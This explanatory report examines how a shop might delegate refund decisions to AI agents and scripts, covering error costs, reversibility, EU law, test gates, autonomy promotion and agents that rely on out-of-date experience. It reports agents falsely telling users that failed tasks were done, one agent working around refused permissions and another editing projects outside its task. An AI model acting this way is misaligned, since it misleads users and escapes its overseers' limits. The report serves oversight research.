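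The log of past decisions is only partly helpful here, because it shows how predictable a decision was under conditions that may be about to change. The shop should also check how often its returns policy, its suppliers' terms and its payment system changed over the past year. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a principle from research on organisations that stable environments allow rigid checking procedures, while uncertain ones need people to step in as problems arise. The toaster recall requests should therefore stay on the fallback path until the terms settle.

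The routine can itself change the cases it handles. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build, defend and test software, lists adversarial exposure among five properties that limit how far to automate an action. An action is exposed if an adversary can shape its inputs. Once customers learn that the shop pays for unopened goods under 50 dollars without question, some will describe opened goods as unopened. The error rate the shop measured before launch will then be too low.

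### Errors that someone would notice

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a shop's refund routine works, because honest customers often complain when they are refused, but dishonest ones usually don't report that they were paid. Other mistakes show up only if someone looks for them. For example, the shop can find refunds for the wrong amount by comparing its payments with its order records.

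Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if its outcome can be precisely verified. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, they would split it into smaller parts until each can be verified with the available checks. For example, when a customer requests a refund for a faulty kettle, order records can confirm that the customer bought it and is still within the return period, so a routine can settle both points. Finding out whether the kettle is faulty may require inspecting it, and that part should stay with a person.

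The check should also be independent of the model that acted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks deterministic and formal checks highest. A second language model that reads the same customer message may misunderstand it in the same way. Comparing the result with the order record avoids that risk. Independence matters because many errors look like ordinary results. Weber and Taneja caught the miscounted support tickets because they already knew the correct answer, but a live system has no known answer to compare with.

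Goodwill payments clearly fail this test. If a parcel arrives late and the agent offers the customer 20 dollars, no record will show that 10 would have been enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect such subjective tasks to need a person to say what counts as a good result, usually over several rounds of feedback. The manager could make part of this decision routine by setting an amount for each day of delay, but she would then be making the judgement herself.

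### What a mistake costs

The cost inequality leaves out the cost of errors. To include it, the shop can multiply the additional error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the saving per case.

At the earlier made-up prices, the shop saves 50 cents a case by no longer having an employee approve each refund. Suppose it then makes errors on an additional 2.6% of refunds, the false-admission rate from Weber and Taneja's reworded questions. If an error costs $15, the expected loss is 0.026 × $15 = $0.39 a case, so the shop still gains 11 cents a case, or $88 a day on 800 refunds. If an error costs $40, the expected loss is $1.04 a case, and the shop loses $432 a day. It breaks even if an error costs about $19.

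For the agent's own routine, which saves 9 cents a case, the same calculation breaks even at an error cost of about $3.46.

This calculation depends on the error rate, and the interval around the 2.6% estimate was wide, from 0.5% to 13.2%. If each error costs $15, the expected loss per case is about 8 cents at the low end and $1.98 at the high end, so the test result is consistent with both a good profit and a heavy loss. A manager with so little evidence could instead limit how much each error can cost. If a wrong refund costs roughly the amount paid, lowering the routine's ceiling from $50 to $19 keeps every such error below the break-even point, although the routine then covers fewer cases.

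An average can also hide a rare disaster. If one request in 10,000 mentions that a product injured someone, and missing that warning costs the shop 50,000 dollars, the risk adds 5 dollars to the expected loss on every request. That is ten times the saving from withdrawing the employee. The routine could pay the correct 30 dollars and still fail, because a person needed to see the message. The guard should therefore send a request to a person whenever it mentions an injury, even if it meets all three conditions for a refund.

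High stakes also increase the cost of monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorously checking an AI agent's work on a high-stakes task can cost so much that it is cheaper to give the task to a person.

### Whether anyone can undo it

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important of its five properties because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". The calculation above depends on this, because a shop can weigh 15 dollars against 50 cents only if paying the 15 dollars fixes the mistake.

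The same decision can be reversible or irreversible depending on which steps the agent is given. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible and sending it to someone outside the organisation as irreversible. The shop could let the agent mark refunds for payment and release the money the next morning, which leaves time to cancel a mistake. It could also pay in store credit, which it can withdraw until the customer spends it. Both options are worse for honest customers, so the shop has to decide whether the protection is worth it.

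*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, nobody can approve each action, so the choice is between automating without that approval and not automating at all. Refunds can usually wait a day, but a suspicious card payment may have to be stopped within seconds.

Deleting a customer's account and order history fails this test if the shop keeps no backup, because an agent that deletes the wrong customer's records also destroys the information needed to restore them. Even if such requests are frequent, stable and cheap to process, a person should approve each deletion first.

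### What people permit in practice

People who use agents at work already apply some of these criteria. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents that edit files and run commands on their computers. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 people, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of permission. Most were also more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or had clearly limited access (81.3%). However, 69.2% were less willing to permit deletion, and 23.4% would never permit it. More than half would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrative control of the machine (56.1%).

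People chose which decisions to hand over partly by whether they could reverse them. One interviewee used backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, to recover from an agent's mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission request show whether the user can reverse the action and how.

Trust in the tool or its vendor also made 57.0% of respondents more willing to grant permission. This is a weaker basis for delegation, because a good reputation does little to show how often an agent will misjudge a particular shop's refunds. A list of the requests that staff always approve is no better a guide, because staff may be approving them out of fatigue.

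Most practitioners (67.3%) were also less willing to permit an action that did not fit the task. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. In the shop, an agent that may "issue refunds under 50 dollars" could start using them to placate customers who complain about slow delivery. The manager should therefore specify the permitted reasons for a refund as well as the maximum amount.

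Refusing permission is just as easy to get wrong. Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the refund agent is not allowed to pay 60 dollars, it might pay 30 dollars twice. A limit on the total paid for each order prevents this, because it restricts the result however the agent reaches it.

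Many people would rather not decide in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants could set standing rules for an agent and set most of them to "ask". Salerno and colleagues' own percentages come from volunteers describing their behaviour with coding agents, so they may not apply to managers who delegate refunds.

### Decisions that need a person by law

A shop with customers in the European Union has to consider Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions,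 the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies equally to scripts and reasoning agents, since both are automated. Sending a difficult request from the routine to a fallback model therefore adds no human involvement. A manager who approved the whole class of requests in advance has not considered the individual request either.

Paying a 30-dollar refund in full is unlikely to cause a problem. Refusing money the customer is legally owed might, and closing an account for suspected fraud is more serious. The safest arrangement is for the routine only to pay refunds, and for a person to decide any refusal or account closure that could cause such a problem.

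The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the proposal as replacing a right not to be subject to automated decisions, while EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes it as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

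Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand and monitor it, intervene, override its output and decline to use it. They do not generally have to approve every decision. Weber and Taneja designed their system so that a person authorises each new routine, but they leave open whether that would satisfy Article 14.

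The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Ordinary refunds are not on the high-risk list. If the shop also let its agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness, and both Article 14 and Article 22 could apply.

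## Testing a routine and widening its autonomy in steps

Even when a decision suits a routine, the routine itself may be faulty, so the shop should test it before letting it pay any customers. The shop must also decide how much the routine may do without approval, and what evidence would justify letting it do more. Several published designs test routines and widen their autonomy in steps, but most of these designs are untried, and some of their tests cannot detect the errors that routines are most likely to make.

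### Four gates before a routine goes live

Weber and Taneja propose four gates that a new routine must pass before it takes over any requests. They are ordered from least to most effort, so that an unsuitable routine can fail before it takes up staff time.

The first gate checks that the shop can switch back to an older version, usually the original reasoning agent. A program confirms that this version still runs with the model, instructions and tools recorded for it. If the supplier has retired the model or the payment system has renamed a field, the new script has to wait until someone repairs the older version. Without this check, the shop might not discover the fault until it needs to switch back.

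The second gate checks that the new routine does not loosen any prohibitions. Each version has a list of prohibitions, such as "never refund more than the order total", and the new list must keep everything on its parent's list. Each prohibition must be a fixed rule that blocks or allows an action without a model's judgement. Comparing the two lists takes almost no compute, and the routine cannot influence the result by behaving well during a test. However, the comparison does not show how the routine behaves.

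The third gate compares the steps the routine takes with those of the older reasoning agent, which serves as the reference. Checking only the final answers would miss a routine that pays the correct refund without first checking whether the account is under fraud review.

The fourth gate is a live comparison that ends with human approval. It starts with a shadow run, in which both versions process the same requests but only the existing version's decisions take effect. Next, the shop splits live requests between the two versions and runs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Finally, a person reviews what would change and approves or refuses it. Weber and Taneja want this person to see the cases where the versions disagreed as well as the overall score. A manager who sees only "97% agreement" cannot tell whether the other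 3% involve minor matters, such as gift cards, or serious ones, such as injuries.

Other systems use some of the same methods. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes four kinds of check that developers apply before storing a skill: tests in an isolated environment, review by a second language model, formal proof that the steps obey set rules, and review by a person. Weber and Taneja differ in that they also use the agent's own past behaviour as the standard.

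### How the third gate sets its tolerance

To compare routes, a program reduces each run to a list of events, such as tool calls, document look-ups, refusals and requests passed to a person. For each tool call, it records the kinds of arguments, such as an order number and an amount, but not their values.

The program selects past requests that together cover every kind of event. It also includes every run in which the agent did something irreversible, refused, triggered a prohibition, passed the request to a person or needed correcting. It hides about a quarter of these runs from whatever generates new routines, so that a routine fitted to the visible runs can still fail the test.

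Consequential events must match exactly. If the reasoning agent passed a request to a person and the script pays it, the script fails.

The other steps can vary because the reasoning agent does not always take the same route either. The program replays the agent several times on each selected request and measures how far each replay departs from the original record. It uses a weighted edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of steps into the other. Suppose ten replays of an old kettle refund differ from the record by zero to two steps, because the agent sometimes looks at the customer's earlier orders and sometimes reads the policy twice. A script that differs from the record by no more than two steps would then be within the agent's own variation.

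A permutation test makes this comparison precise. It pools the agent's distances with the script's, reassigns them at random many times, and counts how often the script looks as unusual as it did in the real grouping. If this rarely happens, the script departs from the record more than the agent does. The test is weak when there are few replays. With three distances for each version, the six can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result has a 5% chance of arising at random. A pass may therefore mean only that the shop ran too few replays.

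With this method, the designers don't have to guess a tolerance, but an erratic agent will produce a very wide one. If the agent takes a different route every time, almost any script would pass. Weber and Taneja would say the gate doesn't apply to such requests instead of counting the pass as evidence.

The gate returns one of three verdicts:

- **Pass:** the consequential events match, and the test finds no more variation than the agent shows by itself.
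- **Decline:** a consequential event differs, and the program rejects the routine without asking anyone.
- **Escalate:** the consequential events match, but the other steps differ by more than the tolerance.

An escalated routine goes on to the live comparison, where it must prove better than the reference, not just no worse. Without the option to escalate, the gate would reject useful changes, such as a script that replaces four look-ups with one.

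### What the gates miss

Weber and Taneja examined the 13 false admissions from their deliberately difficult database questions and concluded that the third gate could not have detected 11 of them, whatever its settings. The questions only read data, so there were no consequential events to compare, and a query with the wrong customer name produces the same list of events as a query with the right one.

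In the refund shop, paying is a consequential event, so the gate would flag a script that paid where the agent had refused. But it would record the same event whether the script paid 30 dollars or 300. Weber and Taneja suggest adding simple checks on values to the record, though they have not tested this. The shop could record whether the amount exceeds the order total and whether the order belongs to the customer. Those checks would catch a 300-dollar refund for a 30-dollar kettle, but not a refund for the wrong item in a two-item order.

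The remaining test is the live comparison, and its margin can be too generous. Weber and Taneja used five percentage points in their own experiment. Given enough data, a routine that made additional errors on 2.6% of requests would easily pass that test. With 800 refunds a day, a five-point margin allows 40 additional errors daily, far more than the break-even points of two for the agent's routine and ten for withdrawing the employee's approval.

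The shop could tighten the margin, but halving it would quadruple the number of requests needed. The table uses a standard approximation for a one-sided test at the 5% level. It assumes that both versions err on 5% of requests and that the shop wants an equally good routine to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Margin | Additional errors tolerated per day | Requests needed for each version | Days, at 400 requests each per day |
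|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40 | 235 | Less than 1 |
| 1.25 points | 10 | 3,760 | 9.4 |
| 0.25 points | 2 | 94,000 | 235 |

A 235-day comparison is hardly practical, since the returns policy may change in that time. The shadow run is more efficient because both versions answer the same requests. Staff can find out which version makes more errors by examining only the requests on which the two disagree.

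The same kind of test can also be too strict. In Weber and Taneja's second experiment, one guard used a memory of past corrections to decide whether to look up documents. The admission test rejected every batch of corrections, so the memory stayed empty and the guard's accuracy stayed flat, which made the method look ineffective. With no corrections to consult, the guard sent every question the same way, which was right fairly often. Adding a handful of corrections made it slightly less accurate, so the test rejected each batch and the memory could not build up.

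Saving the rejected corrections for later attempts did not help, because of the imbalance described earlier. Correcting that imbalance raised the guard's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but little of the gain carried over to unfamiliar kinds of questions. A shop that wants its guard to learn should therefore let it collect a balanced set of cases before the first test.

The four gates don't test the guard itself, and they don't retest existing routines when the shop adds a new one. Weber and Taneja found that adding a routine can make an existing one unsafe. As they added procedures in the cost experiment described earlier, the guard still handled the questions that the procedures covered, but it sent 29 questions that no procedure could answer to a procedure for a similar question. All 29 errors occurred when the guard had at least 20 procedures, including a similar one. Under those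 conditions, it wrongly accepted 18.8% of the questions that no procedure could answer. Weber and Taneja conclude that adding a routine should trigger new tests of the existing ones.

*FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system that answers questions about company filings, accepts a new skill only if it improves accuracy on the questions it targets without making any correct answer in a protected set wrong. The skill must also stay inactive on a set of questions outside its scope, and a single false activation blocks it. The refund shop could build a similar out-of-scope set from repair requests, exchanges and complaints.

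Weber and Taneja tested the guard, the costs and a non-inferiority comparison, and worked out by analysis what the third gate fails to detect. They have not run a routine through all four gates.

### Earning autonomy through a track record

The gates determine whether a routine may go live, but not how much it may do without approval. Guidance on AI agents commonly recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent shows it is reliable, which leaves the shop to decide what counts as proof of reliability.

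*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives one of the more exact schemes for widening an agent's autonomy. The agent moves through four tiers separately for each skill, so it could handle standard refunds independently while still drafting replies to complaints. In the first tier, it only observes people at work. In the second, it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the third, its outputs are carried out only after a person approves each one. In the fourth, it acts independently, and people deal with exceptions.

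Moving from observation to drafting needs only a person's authorisation. Each later promotion, meaning a widening of what the agent may do without approval, depends on the correction rate. This is the share of the agent's outputs that a reviewer had to correct. The program calculates it over successive windows, such as 50 refunds at a time, and allows promotion only if all of these conditions hold:

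- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, if the shop has a validated way of scoring them.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose reviewers correct 9, 7, 4 and then 2 refunds in four windows of 50. The correction rate has fallen from 18% to 4%. If the limit is 4% and the quality scores are also good enough, the manager may promote the agent.

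Requiring the correction rate to fall suits an agent that is still learning, but it makes little sense for a script that works from the start. If reviewers never correct the script, its rate stays at zero and cannot fall, so the rule, read literally, would never promote it. A shop could drop this condition for fixed scripts and rely on the limit.

The rule also assumes that reviewers check carefully, since a low correction rate may only mean that they have stopped. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) would therefore count a system as having human approval only if the approval log shows substantive review, not just because a setting requires someone to click "approve".

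*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, bases promotion on time as well as errors. An agent needs at least three work cycles to move from assisting people to producing work that they fully review. It needs at least five more before they review only a sample, and at least eight more before they rely on periodic audits. Each promotion also requires an error rate below a threshold, no critical errors, and enough team capacity for the checking required at the new tier. If a cycle is a two-week sprint, as in Bara's illustration, the whole progression takes at least 32 weeks.

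Bara also requires people to review every output when an error could cause serious legal, financial or safety harm, however well the agent has performed. This limit is sensible because a rare disaster may not appear in the agent's record. However, counting cycles does not show how much evidence the shop has, since one cycle might contain 8,000 standard refunds or two warranty claims.

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, ask whether an agent's claim to have finished its work is independently confirmed. They propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. Before an agent may hand back work without step-by-step approval, each claim of completion needs either an independent check made after the last change or an explicit warning that there was none. Before it may run several sessions that build on one another, at least 95% of its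 claims should have such a check.

Current practice is far from that target. In 45 recorded sessions, only 42.2% of the tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing had an independent check. The sessions came from one developer using one product, so other teams' rates may be very different. The prototype also recorded only whether a check ran, not whether it passed. A refund shop would need a read-back, which means checking the stored result of an action after taking it. The shop could not rely on the agent's message that it had paid a refund until the payment system showed the correct amount on the correct order.

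| Proposal | Evidence for promotion | What its authors have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Falling and low correction rate, with recorded human authorisation | Quality scores from a language model on 40 to 60 prompts per group, but not the tiers |
| Bara | Three, five and eight cycles below an error threshold | No field test |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Independent checks of completed work | Current rates in 45 sessions, but not promotion |

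*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes agents that repair computer networks, and tracks how often the system has to reverse an agent's actions as well as success and error rates. The refund shop could count cancelled payments in the same way, which would reveal some errors that reviewers had missed.

An agent without a long record could also gain autonomy if reliable checks constrain its work. Bakal (2026) proposes this approach in *Knowledge Activation*, using scripts that test whether an action meets an organisation's standards. If the shop's scripts can confirm the customer, the order, the amount and the absence of an earlier refund, they rule out many errors from the first day. The shop then has less to learn from the agent's track record, though it still needs that record to check whether goods described as unopened really were. Bakal reports that a survey of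 67 engineers at Yahoo found benefits from the wider framework, but the survey did not test whether granting autonomy this way prevents errors.

### How many cases justify promotion

A clean record on a few dozen cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the shop reviews 50 refunds and promotes the routine if staff correct no more than two. If the routine errs 10% of the time, its chance of passing is the sum of its chances of making zero, one or two errors:

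0.9^50 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49 + 1,225 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^48 ≈ 0.112

The routine therefore passes about 11% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and reviewers catch them all. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, it passes 54% of the time. Also requiring the correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier hardly helps, because the rate often falls by chance. This requirement reduces the 11% pass rate only to about 10%.

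A faulty routine is much more likely to pass if it can try repeatedly. At 800 refunds a day, the shop completes 16 windows of 50, and a routine with a 10% error rate has about an 85% chance of staying within the two-correction limit in at least one of them on the first day. The shop should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance or require several successful windows in a row. Requiring three in a row would reduce the faulty routine's chance of passing any given attempt to about 0.14%, but a good routine with a 2% error rate would also fail about 22% of the time.

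To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 cases without an error. A routine with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 0.99^n chance of making no errors in n cases, and this falls below 5% at n = 299. If staff find one error, the shop needs 473 cases in total for the same claim, and if they find two, it needs 628.

Even a good routine can fail this test. One that errs only 0.5% of the time has about a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. The shop can give such a routine a better chance of passing by planning a larger sample and allowing a few errors.

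Under the shop's made-up prices, the agent's own routine needs a stricter limit of 0.25%, and showing that it meets this limit takes 1,197 cases without an error. If an employee spends a minute reviewing each case, the review costs about 600 dollars, which the routine's savings recover in just over eight days.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, allows a result of "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence to pass or fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. The same 90% success rate is still inconclusive after 100 trials and only just passes after 200.

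Some developers accept far less evidence. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) tests each new skill on at most four tasks, compares the results with those from using no skills, and admits the skill if its estimated benefit is above zero, so one unusually good result could be enough. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) instead judges a new skill by the lower 95% confidence bound on its improvement, and also checks that the skill does not make performance on earlier kinds of task much worse.

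All these calculations assume that the sample resembles the requests the routine will handle later. This assumption often fails for scripts, because they repeat the same error whenever a particular condition arises. A script that mishandles the last day of the month could process thousands of refunds correctly between the 5th and the 25th. The shop should therefore include month-ends, sales periods and unusual payment methods in its tests, and examine the results for each group separately. *ESCROW* (2026) sets a minimum pass rate for every category of case, so that good results in one cannot hide a decline in another, but its guarantee is exact only for the cases it runs.

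A pilot in Utah shows why it matters how the shop counts cases. The state is letting an AI agent from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the agent may handle that category alone. By contrast, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a review of the first 250 patients. Healthesystems also gives 250 patients and adds that clinicians will review decisions for the next 1,000.

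If there are no errors in 250 cases, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. If all 250 cases belong to one category, this bound applies to that category. If they are spread across all 192 drugs, there are only about 1.3 patients per drug on average (assuming one renewal per patient), which provides almost no evidence about any particular drug.

Collecting enough evidence about rare decisions may take a long time. If the shop receives five gift-card refunds a day, it needs about two months to collect 299 cases. *Learning by Doing* (2026) lets an agent use a skill in the meantime but labels the skill provisional if the evidence for it comes from a single source. The skill's trust score stays low until the skill has had enough trials, and a trial counts only if evidence stronger than the agent's own report confirms the outcome.

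Older cases may stop being relevant while the shop collects new ones. Under the rules in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), expired or inapplicable evidence cannot support a promotion. If the shop changes its return period from 30 days to 14, it should restart its count for refunds that depend on the deadline.

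## How routines fail when conditions change

When the shop shortens its own return period, it knows that its old evidence no longer applies. But suppose the company that processes its payments starts reading refund amounts in cents rather than dollars. For a $30 refund, the refund script still sends 30, the payment system accepts the request, and the customer receives 30 cents. This is a silent change, meaning a change in a tool, rule or environment that produces no error message. Every refund before that day was correct, so the routine's track record does not reveal the problem.

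Unlike a script, a reasoning agent could notice the change by reading the payment system's current documentation before it pays. In the most direct test so far, agents that had done the task before usually didn't read the documentation first.

### A renamed calendar field

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each with two versions that differ in one detail. An agent first completed a task on one version, with up to ten attempts, and then received a similar task in the same conversation. The service either still ran the same version, so the agent's experience was valid, or had switched to the other, so the experience was out of date. In a third arm, the agent had no earlier task. The researchers ran every change in both directions on the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty between the versions cannot explain a gap between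 valid and out-of-date experience.

One of the changes renamed the calendar's field for event participants from "attendees" to "guests". Before the change, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event using "attendees", and the calendar stored both participants. After the change, a user asked for a 60-minute security review with Grace and Erin. The tool definition (the description of the tool sent to the model with each request) now listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unrecognised field and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. The same model used "guests" correctly when it hadn't done the earlier task.

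Other changes replace an end time with a duration, rename the priority levels, or reverse the meaning of a number, so that 1 becomes the lowest priority instead of the highest. Both numberings appear across the reference documentation of Todoist, a real task-list service, and two connectors that other developers wrote for it.

### Worse than no experience

The table gives average success rates for the six models in the experiment (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash).

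| What changed | Where the current version is explained | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A field or its permitted values | Documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| A field or its permitted values | Documentation and tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| The meaning of a number | Documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| The meaning of a number | Nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

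The result in the second row is the hardest to excuse, because the model had the current field names and still failed about half the time.

The last row covers incomplete documentation that gives only a value's range, such as "an integer from 1 to 4". The user's earlier request explained what the numbers meant, but the final request did not. Agents without experience had to guess, and they did well when the service matched their assumptions. For example, they succeeded every time when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Valid experience raised success from 63% to 100%, which is why an agent is given a memory, but out-of-date experience lowered it to 23%.

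An agent in this last situation can't fairly be called careless, because a user had told it the rule and nothing in the documentation contradicted it. The 23% therefore measures how much damage a silent change does when the documentation is thin. In the other three rows, agents failed to use available information.

Users would seldom have learned of either kind of failure from the agent. Among failed runs with out-of-date experience, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 runs with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation.

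### Copying the last call

Experienced agents mostly failed because they stopped looking things up. Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation gave the field names, and in 70% of runs where it explained a number whose meaning differed between versions. At most 6% of experienced agents searched before making a change.

Old documentation left in the conversation cannot explain much of the agent's repeated use of old fields. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks involving a renamed field or a changed structure, the agent had never opened the documentation. In 61% of those runs it still used the old field in the next task, so a single successful call was enough for the agent to repeat it.

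The agents' written reasoning would not have helped a supervisor spot the problem. In runs with any written reasoning, it mentioned the earlier task about as often when the experience was valid (24%) as when it was out of date (25%). In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool definition no longer listed the duration field but used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

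The runs that recovered did so by reading back the stored result. In one set of 350 runs with out-of-date experience, 184 used the old form and never read the result back, and 183 of those failed. Another 97 used the old form but read the result back, and 94 of those corrected it.

Whether an agent read back depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.8-Flash did so after every change it made. With complete documentation, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never did. With incomplete documentation, Qwen succeeded in 93% of runs after a change and GLM in 40%, while the other four models managed 2% or less. Leaving out Qwen lowers the average success rate from 23% to about 9%. A shop can check its own model by giving it a few test refunds and seeing whether it looks at the payment record afterwards.

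### Longer histories, notes and scripts

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents' success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. When the earlier experience was still valid, success stayed between 97% and 100%. At 800 refunds a day, the shop's agent will have a much longer history than ten tasks, and the experiment does not show where the decline would level off.

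Agents often keep their experience outside the conversation, so the researchers also tested memory stored as notes and scripts. The final request referred back to the earlier one, for example to "my review panel", so that agents would need the memory. Agents without memory succeeded in only 3% to 10% of these tasks.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
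|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 100% | 47% |
| A note it wrote for itself | 99% | 72% |
| The three most relevant entries from that note | 96% | 76% |
| A reusable script and a note | 91% | 61% |

Wiping the agent's memory after every suspected change would be a poor remedy here, because agents with an outdated memory still did much better than agents with none. The agents nearly always remembered the right people but entered them in the wrong field. Between 60% and 73% of the notes recorded the old field or value, as did 92% of the notes that accompanied a script. The shop could keep such details out of its agent's notes, recording which supplier handles its own refunds but not how to fill in the payment request, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

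In the script condition, a model could still read the result and rewrite the script. A refund script that runs without a model would send the old request every time.

### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues tried several additions that might make an agent check. The table gives the results for agents that had complete documentation and out-of-date experience. For comparison, agents with valid experience succeeded every time and used an average of 2.9 model calls per task.

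| Addition | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| A version number and an update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| An instruction to read the documentation, in the agent's standing instructions | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction, beside the request | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself, beside the request | 99% | 2.9 |
| A service that returns the stored record after each change | 79% | 4.6 |
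| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

The update notice barely helped, perhaps partly because it was in the tool descriptions. Even the full documentation raised success only to 55% when the researchers put it there. A notice beside the request might work better.

Position mattered just as much for the instruction to read the documentation. When it was in the standing instructions, 98% of agents followed it during the earlier task but only 4% did during the final one, when they already had a successful call to copy. Every agent followed it when it was placed beside the request. This placement added work even when nothing had changed, since agents with valid experience needed 3.6 calls instead of 2.9 and read 40% more text.

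Telling agents to search the documentation helps little if the documentation lacks the answer. When it was incomplete, every agent searched it, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. Having agents read back the result raised success to 69%, at 10.6 calls per task compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience. Those calls include finding and fixing the error, so tasks without an error should take fewer, though the researchers did not measure how many fewer.

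Returning the stored record after every change provides the same information more efficiently, and it added no calls when the agent's past experience still applied. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the wrong result and did not try again.

Agents also copy a read-back if they find one in an earlier example. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included this step, 84% of agents read back in the final task and 88% succeeded, compared with 30% and 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. Xu and colleagues warn researchers who test agents on invented histories about this effect. The shop can use it by including the read-back in every worked example it saves.

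A fixed script can do a read-back without model calls. After paying, it requests the payment record and compares the amount with the one it intended. If the amounts differ, the script stops and sends the case to a person. This works only if the record is unambiguous. The experimental services displayed a priority as "Highest" and a weekday by name, but if a payment system showed only "30", a mistaken refund of 30 cents would pass the check.

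### Whether real services behave this way

These results come from short tasks on small invented services, with one change at a time. Their central assumption is that a service will accept a wrong request without returning an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on live commercial services by sending slightly altered requests and comparing the responses.

One service searches for people by job level and company size. A search using its term for a vice president, "vp", found 28,417 people, while a search for "vice_president" found none and returned no error. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the filter, reported success and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as when they left the size out.

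Across 27 vendors, the response to a request that broke a rule depended on how the service published that rule. If the rule appeared in a form that software can enforce, such as a list of permitted values, all 111 such requests produced an error. If it appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. In a separate check, four of five services ignored a field they did not recognise, as the invented calendar did with "attendees".

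The perfect score for enforceable rules may not hold in other setups. All the requests passed through an intermediary called Monid, which raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. A shop that connects directly to its payment company may have no such check. The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid. The tests also covered only requests that read data and cost no more than two cents each, so payment systems may be stricter.

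Enforceable rules are also uncommon. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 fields in 2,501 public interface descriptions and found that only 15.2% had any rule that software could check.

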